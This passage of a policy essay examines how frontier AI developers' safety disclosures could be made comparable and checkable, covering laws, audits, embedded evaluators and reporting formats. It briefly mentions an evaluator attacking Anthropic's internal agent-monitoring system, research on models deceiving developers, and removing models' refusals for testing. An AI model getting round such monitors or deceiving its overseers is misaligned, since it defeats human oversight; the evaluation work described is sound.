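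But there are good reasons for having two documents. The Preparedness Framework covers dangerous models regardless of how much computing power went into them. OpenAI wants to be free to revise it as the science changes, while lawyers in two jurisdictions need stable terms. The new document is also broader in places. It includes harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risk that OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, though OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory.

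The split probably reduces OpenAI's legal exposure, because its firmest promises are now outside the document it designated as its framework under SB 53. Nothing published shows that OpenAI separated the documents to avoid fines. A false statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk could still be illegal in either document, and a court might read the two together, since OpenAI writes that they jointly describe its practices. California could settle the matter by treating every published safety commitment as part of a developer's framework, but companies might then publish fewer commitments.

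### What Europe can enforce

The EU's AI Act is binding, and companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice and use it to show that they comply. Those that don't sign have to show compliance in other ways. In August 2025, the European Commission's list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list.

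Mistral signed the Code but had published no safety framework by June 2026. The Code requires companies to send a full framework to the Commission's AI Office, but to publish a summary only where necessary. Mistral may therefore have given the office a framework that the public has never seen. For this reason, the lack of a published framework is weaker evidence of non-compliance in Europe than under the state laws.

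Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and require developers to reduce risks. In serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. The Commission could fine a developer with revenue of $20 billion up to $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. These powers have existed for only four months, so it is too early to judge how firmly the Commission will use them.

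A very different European rule took effect on December 2. It bans AI apps that undress people in pictures and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, the European Commission and the National Law Review reported. Legislators added it to the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. The ban applies regardless of a company's revenue, computing power or promises, so it suits cases like Grok's, in which three developers refused but protected nobody because a fourth complied. Legislators could write this ban because almost everyone agrees on what the product should not do. They could hardly write one for a model that finds software flaws, since defenders need that ability too.

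### The order against Fable 5

None of the three state laws lets officials stop the release of a dangerous model. Officials can fine a large developer for failing to publish a safety framework or to follow it, but a developer that makes the required disclosures and follows its framework may release any model under these laws. The federal government has gone further. In June 2026, the Commerce Department cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its launch.

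The order was much faster than any lawsuit under SB 53 could have been. It was also an ad hoc decision about one product rather than a rule that every developer could read beforehand. Anthropic had already restricted the more dangerous Mythos and put safeguards on Fable, but still couldn't be sure the government would accept the release. Competitors learned that officials might intervene, but not which test result or safeguard would satisfy them. The government later restricted OpenAI's Sol as well.

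The order came after the launch, so customers had already had access to the model for some days. The developer of a hosted model can at least switch off access. If a company had released the weights of an equally capable model, the same order would have come too late, and a foreign company might not have obeyed it. This kind of control therefore works best against American developers of closed models, which also publish the most about their safeguards.

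## What would make safety disclosures comparable and checkable?

Laws can make a developer publish more, but longer documents don't help if readers can't compare companies' results or check them. Researchers and some developers have proposed remedies, from common reporting forms to inspectors inside the companies. These remedies all have to allow for the fact that developers have good reasons to use different practices and to keep some information secret.

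### Reasons to differ and to withhold

A developer that published a weapons test with its model's best answers would be publishing instructions for making weapons. Some commercial secrets deserve protection too, because a company that spent a year improving its training method would lose its lead if it had to describe the method in a system card. When Anthropic cut evidence from an outside assessment this autumn, it said the evidence could speed up other AI developers. Withholding it protects Anthropic's business, and perhaps also the public if AI is already advancing too fast. Because safety and commercial reasons can overlap, a company can often find a safety reason for a cut it would want to make anyway.

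Testing methods are still immature, and a rule that prescribes one could keep a bad method in use. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1, on a version of a virology test in which each question had one correct answer. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later asked both models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, use the case to show how much the format matters. If a law had prescribed the easier version, developers would have kept publishing comparable scores that missed the improvement. This is a reason not to prescribe the test, but a law could still require developers to state which version they used.

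The cost falls hardest on small developers. A $1 million audit would take a tenth of annual revenue from a company that earns $10 million, but a negligible share from a leading developer.

### The flaws that two companies won't describe

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

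The main reason for secrecy is convincing. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a small repair won't fix them, and the owners of affected systems have to move to a different kind of encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Anyone who learned the method now would have months to use it against organisations that move more slowly. The companies did publish what defenders most need to know, which is that the newer "post-quantum" standards are unaffected and everyone should switch to them.

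Withholding details still makes it harder for outsiders to judge the danger and respond to it. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. These statements could both be true if the danger is serious but will take time to develop, but outsiders can't tell whether that is the case. A bank that doesn't know which algorithms are weak also can't decide which of its systems to move to other algorithms first.

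Keeping the dates secret is harder to justify. The companies write that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders cannot check this without knowing when the companies found them. Exact dates might reveal something about how the models work, but the government could confirm how many days passed between discovery and report without publishing either date.

### A common form for test results

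The most developed proposal for comparable reporting is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The criteria cover, for example, how many questions a test had, who wrote the answers and which safeguards were on. A report gets one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. McCaslin and colleagues wrote example answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

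Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they compared, and no report met the other seven. No report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete description of what result would have proved its conclusions wrong.

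Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was somewhat better than its predecessors but not how it compared with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

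The trial has limits. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they concede that the scoring involved some subjective judgement. The reports also came out before the checklist did, so the developers weren't trying to meet it.

STREAM's main weakness, which its designers acknowledge, is that it assesses how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could get full marks for clearly describing a poor test. A shared reporting format also wouldn't make developers agree on what counts as dangerous. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) points out that companies differ substantially in how they turn their thresholds into tests, so two of them can mean different things by "below the threshold". *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes another reporting format, which also doesn't settle whether a score is safe enough.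 If such formats multiply, each developer can choose the one that makes it look best.

### Rewriting a vague sentence

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) finds that developers who summarise attack exercises almost never publish the protocol or the reasons for their threshold. An invented example of such a summary might be:

> Extensive expert testing found that the model does not provide meaningful help with biological weapons.

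Nobody could show this sentence to be wrong. A checkable version, also invented, might be:

> We tested a copy of version 3.1, the version we released, with its refusals removed. We asked it 200 unpublished questions about failed virology experiments. It could search the web and gave one answer to each, with up to an hour per question. It scored 52%, with a 95% range of 45% to 59%. Before the test, we had registered with a government institute that we would rule out expert-level help only if the whole range was below 60%. Otherwise, we would have delayed the release and run a trial with novices.

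The range comes from the usual formula for a percentage:

0.52 ± 1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 200) ≈ 0.52 ± 0.07.

With 50 questions instead of 200, the same score would have a range of 38% to 66%, so the developer could not have ruled out expert-level help and would have had to delay the release. Readers of the vague sentence could not tell which test the company had run.

Most of the better version could safely be public.

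| Field | Safe to publish | For a trusted reviewer only |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version tested and how it differs from the released one | How the developer removed the refusals |
| Test | Subject, format, number of questions, one sample with dangerous parts blacked out | The other questions and the answers |
| Elicitation | Tools, time and number of attempts | Prompts that worked unusually well |
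| Result | Overall score, with the score of human experts | Scores by topic, which could show an attacker where the model is strongest |
| Uncertainty | Range and number of runs | Nothing |
| Consequence | The rule, when the developer set it and what it decided | Details of filters that an attacker could use |

For the last column, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, which confirms in the system card that it has seen them. The developer then loses no points for leaving them out.

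A dishonest company could still fill in all six fields without running the test, and only someone with access to its records or its model could find out.

### A short version and a full one

Layered disclosure gives the public a summary and a regulator or auditor the full document. The EU's Code of Practice applies this approach to safety frameworks, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies it to risk reports. Anthropic promises to disclose every cut in the public version, normally with a brief reason. Outside reviewers get a nearly complete version, and Anthropic asks them to state publicly whether the cuts are reasonable and whether any are relevant to a disagreement.

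Anthropic must get an outside review only when the report covers a model it believes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the cuts to the report are so large that readers can't meaningfully assess the conclusions. The first condition is weaker because a company unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold can avoid the requirement by deciding that it hasn't. Anthropic's Trust can still ask for a review.

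METR tried such a review in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But it thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then, which readers would not have learned from Anthropic's own report. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after July 15, so it could hardly affect how Anthropic used those models.

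In a companion study published the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list important evidence it couldn't discuss, which is much better than redacting it without telling readers. But METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. A second reviewer with the same access would help more than a longer public summary.

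### Auditing a company against its own promises

A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what it promised, such as running its cyberattack tests on schedule. Illinois will require yearly audits of this kind from 2028, and Anthropic already commissions a narrower review of its procedures.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to also judge companies against regulations and industry best practice. They define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more internal information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and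 the second, as a near-term goal, for the leading developers.

Naming the level would prevent a misunderstanding common in financial auditing, where the public tends to think a clean audit guarantees that there was no fraud. If a company passed at the first level, readers would know that the auditor mostly relied on what the company said.

However, even full access would not let auditors verify the vague promises that Stelling and colleagues found in many frameworks. If a developer has written that it "may consider" a pause, its conduct is consistent with that wording whether or not it pauses.

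### Can an auditor be independent of the company it audits?

In the pilots so far, the developer has chosen the evaluator, granted access and usually kept the right to remove confidential information. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, which gave each company a knowledgeable critic that was also a direct competitor. Since then, outside organisations have worked inside both companies.

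Encouragingly, evaluators invited in by AI companies have found and published results unwelcome to those companies. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first assessment of its kind. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, OpenAI agreed to extend their planned two days on site to six. But these companies chose to invite evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may be more willing to commission a one-off review when it expects a good result.

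Money is the most familiar threat to auditors' independence. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals, as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. This is hard to avoid in frontier AI because few companies train such models. Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no shares in it and don't depend on it financially or operationally (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

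A large firm depends less on any one client but may have other conflicts of interest. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture can survive without Anthropic's fees, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and bad news about a leading model could hurt that business. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation yet.

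Evaluators can depend on a company for access as much as for money, as METR's worry about future invitations showed. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. This is an important protection, but METR's November assessment shows that a company can leave the conclusions unchanged and still remove most of the evidence for them.

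OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what staff tell it in conversation, such as that a monitor was switched off for a week, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

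This rule has some justification, since an engineer may be mistaken and a formal confirmation is better evidence than an informal remark. But it lets the company control the kind of evidence it is least likely to have written down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

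Auditors would be more independent if developers paid into a common fund and somebody else assigned the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose new ways of paying auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a public-interest body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Nuclear regulation in the US goes further. The regulator stations at least two of its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and the plant's owner doesn't choose them. The proposal for private auditors deserves some caution because several of the people behind it work for organisations, including METR and Apollo, that evaluate AI companies.

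### Reporting near misses

In the United States, a pilot who narrowly avoids an accident can report it confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish anyone. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported this way. Brundage and colleagues conclude from aviation that near misses are often early signs of later failures, and that people report them only if the system is independent and protects them from retaliation.

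An AI version might have helped in 2026. Anthropic searched its records and found its own break-ins only after OpenAI's public admission in July. A confidential warning in early June, soon after OpenAI's first signs of trouble, could have prompted the same search about seven weeks earlier.

No one seems to have tried such a system for AI developers, though the members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange some information about threats. Anonymity would be difficult because, while thousands of airline crews fly similar aircraft, only a few companies train frontier models, and a description of an incident might identify one of them. The system would also need a limit, so that a company couldn't hide a break-in at another organisation by filing it as a near miss. Staff can report only what they notice, so a developer with poor monitoring would have little to report.

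### Testing by governments

Government institutes in Britain and the United States already test some models before release. They don't depend on fees from developers, and they can handle secrets that private auditors may not be allowed to see. Some have also had deeper access than most outside testers, including to models' reasoning and internal documents.

Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with development, and prefer private auditors under public supervision. An institute that relies on voluntary access also has to worry about losing that access. Governments have their own interests too. The NSA, for example, both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, so it may have reasons unrelated to public safety for keeping a cryptographic weakness secret.

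### What happens to developers that refuse?

These remedies differ in whether they would change how developers behave or mainly what they write, and in how they could affect a company that doesn't participate.

| Remedy | Direct effect | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Common reporting form | Better documents | Outsiders can only mark the missing answers |
| Public summary and full version | Better documents; conduct only if the reader can demand changes | No effect unless a law requires it |
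| External review of risk reports | Better reasoning; conduct only if the company responds | No report to review |
| Compliance audit | Conduct, as far as the company has made clear promises | No framework or records to audit |
| Near-miss reporting | Conduct, if others act on the warnings | It may benefit from others' warnings but gives none |
| Government testing | Finds dangers in the model itself | The institute can still test a released model |

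Brundage and colleagues worry that voluntary audits would put costs on responsible companies and leave the public exposed to less responsible ones. They suggest that governments require audits of the models they buy, and that insurers offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. This would put pressure on any developer that wants large customers, but it would do little about open-weight models that people download for free, since criminals have no reason to care whether a model has been audited.

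Testing released models is the only remedy in the table that works without the developer's consent. A government institute could download a model from DeepSeek or Mistral, remove its refusals, run the same tests it uses for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and publish the results in a common form. Deployers could then compare models whose developers had disclosed nothing about severe risks. But the institute would get the model at the same time as everyone else, and couldn't see how the developer had used the model internally before release.
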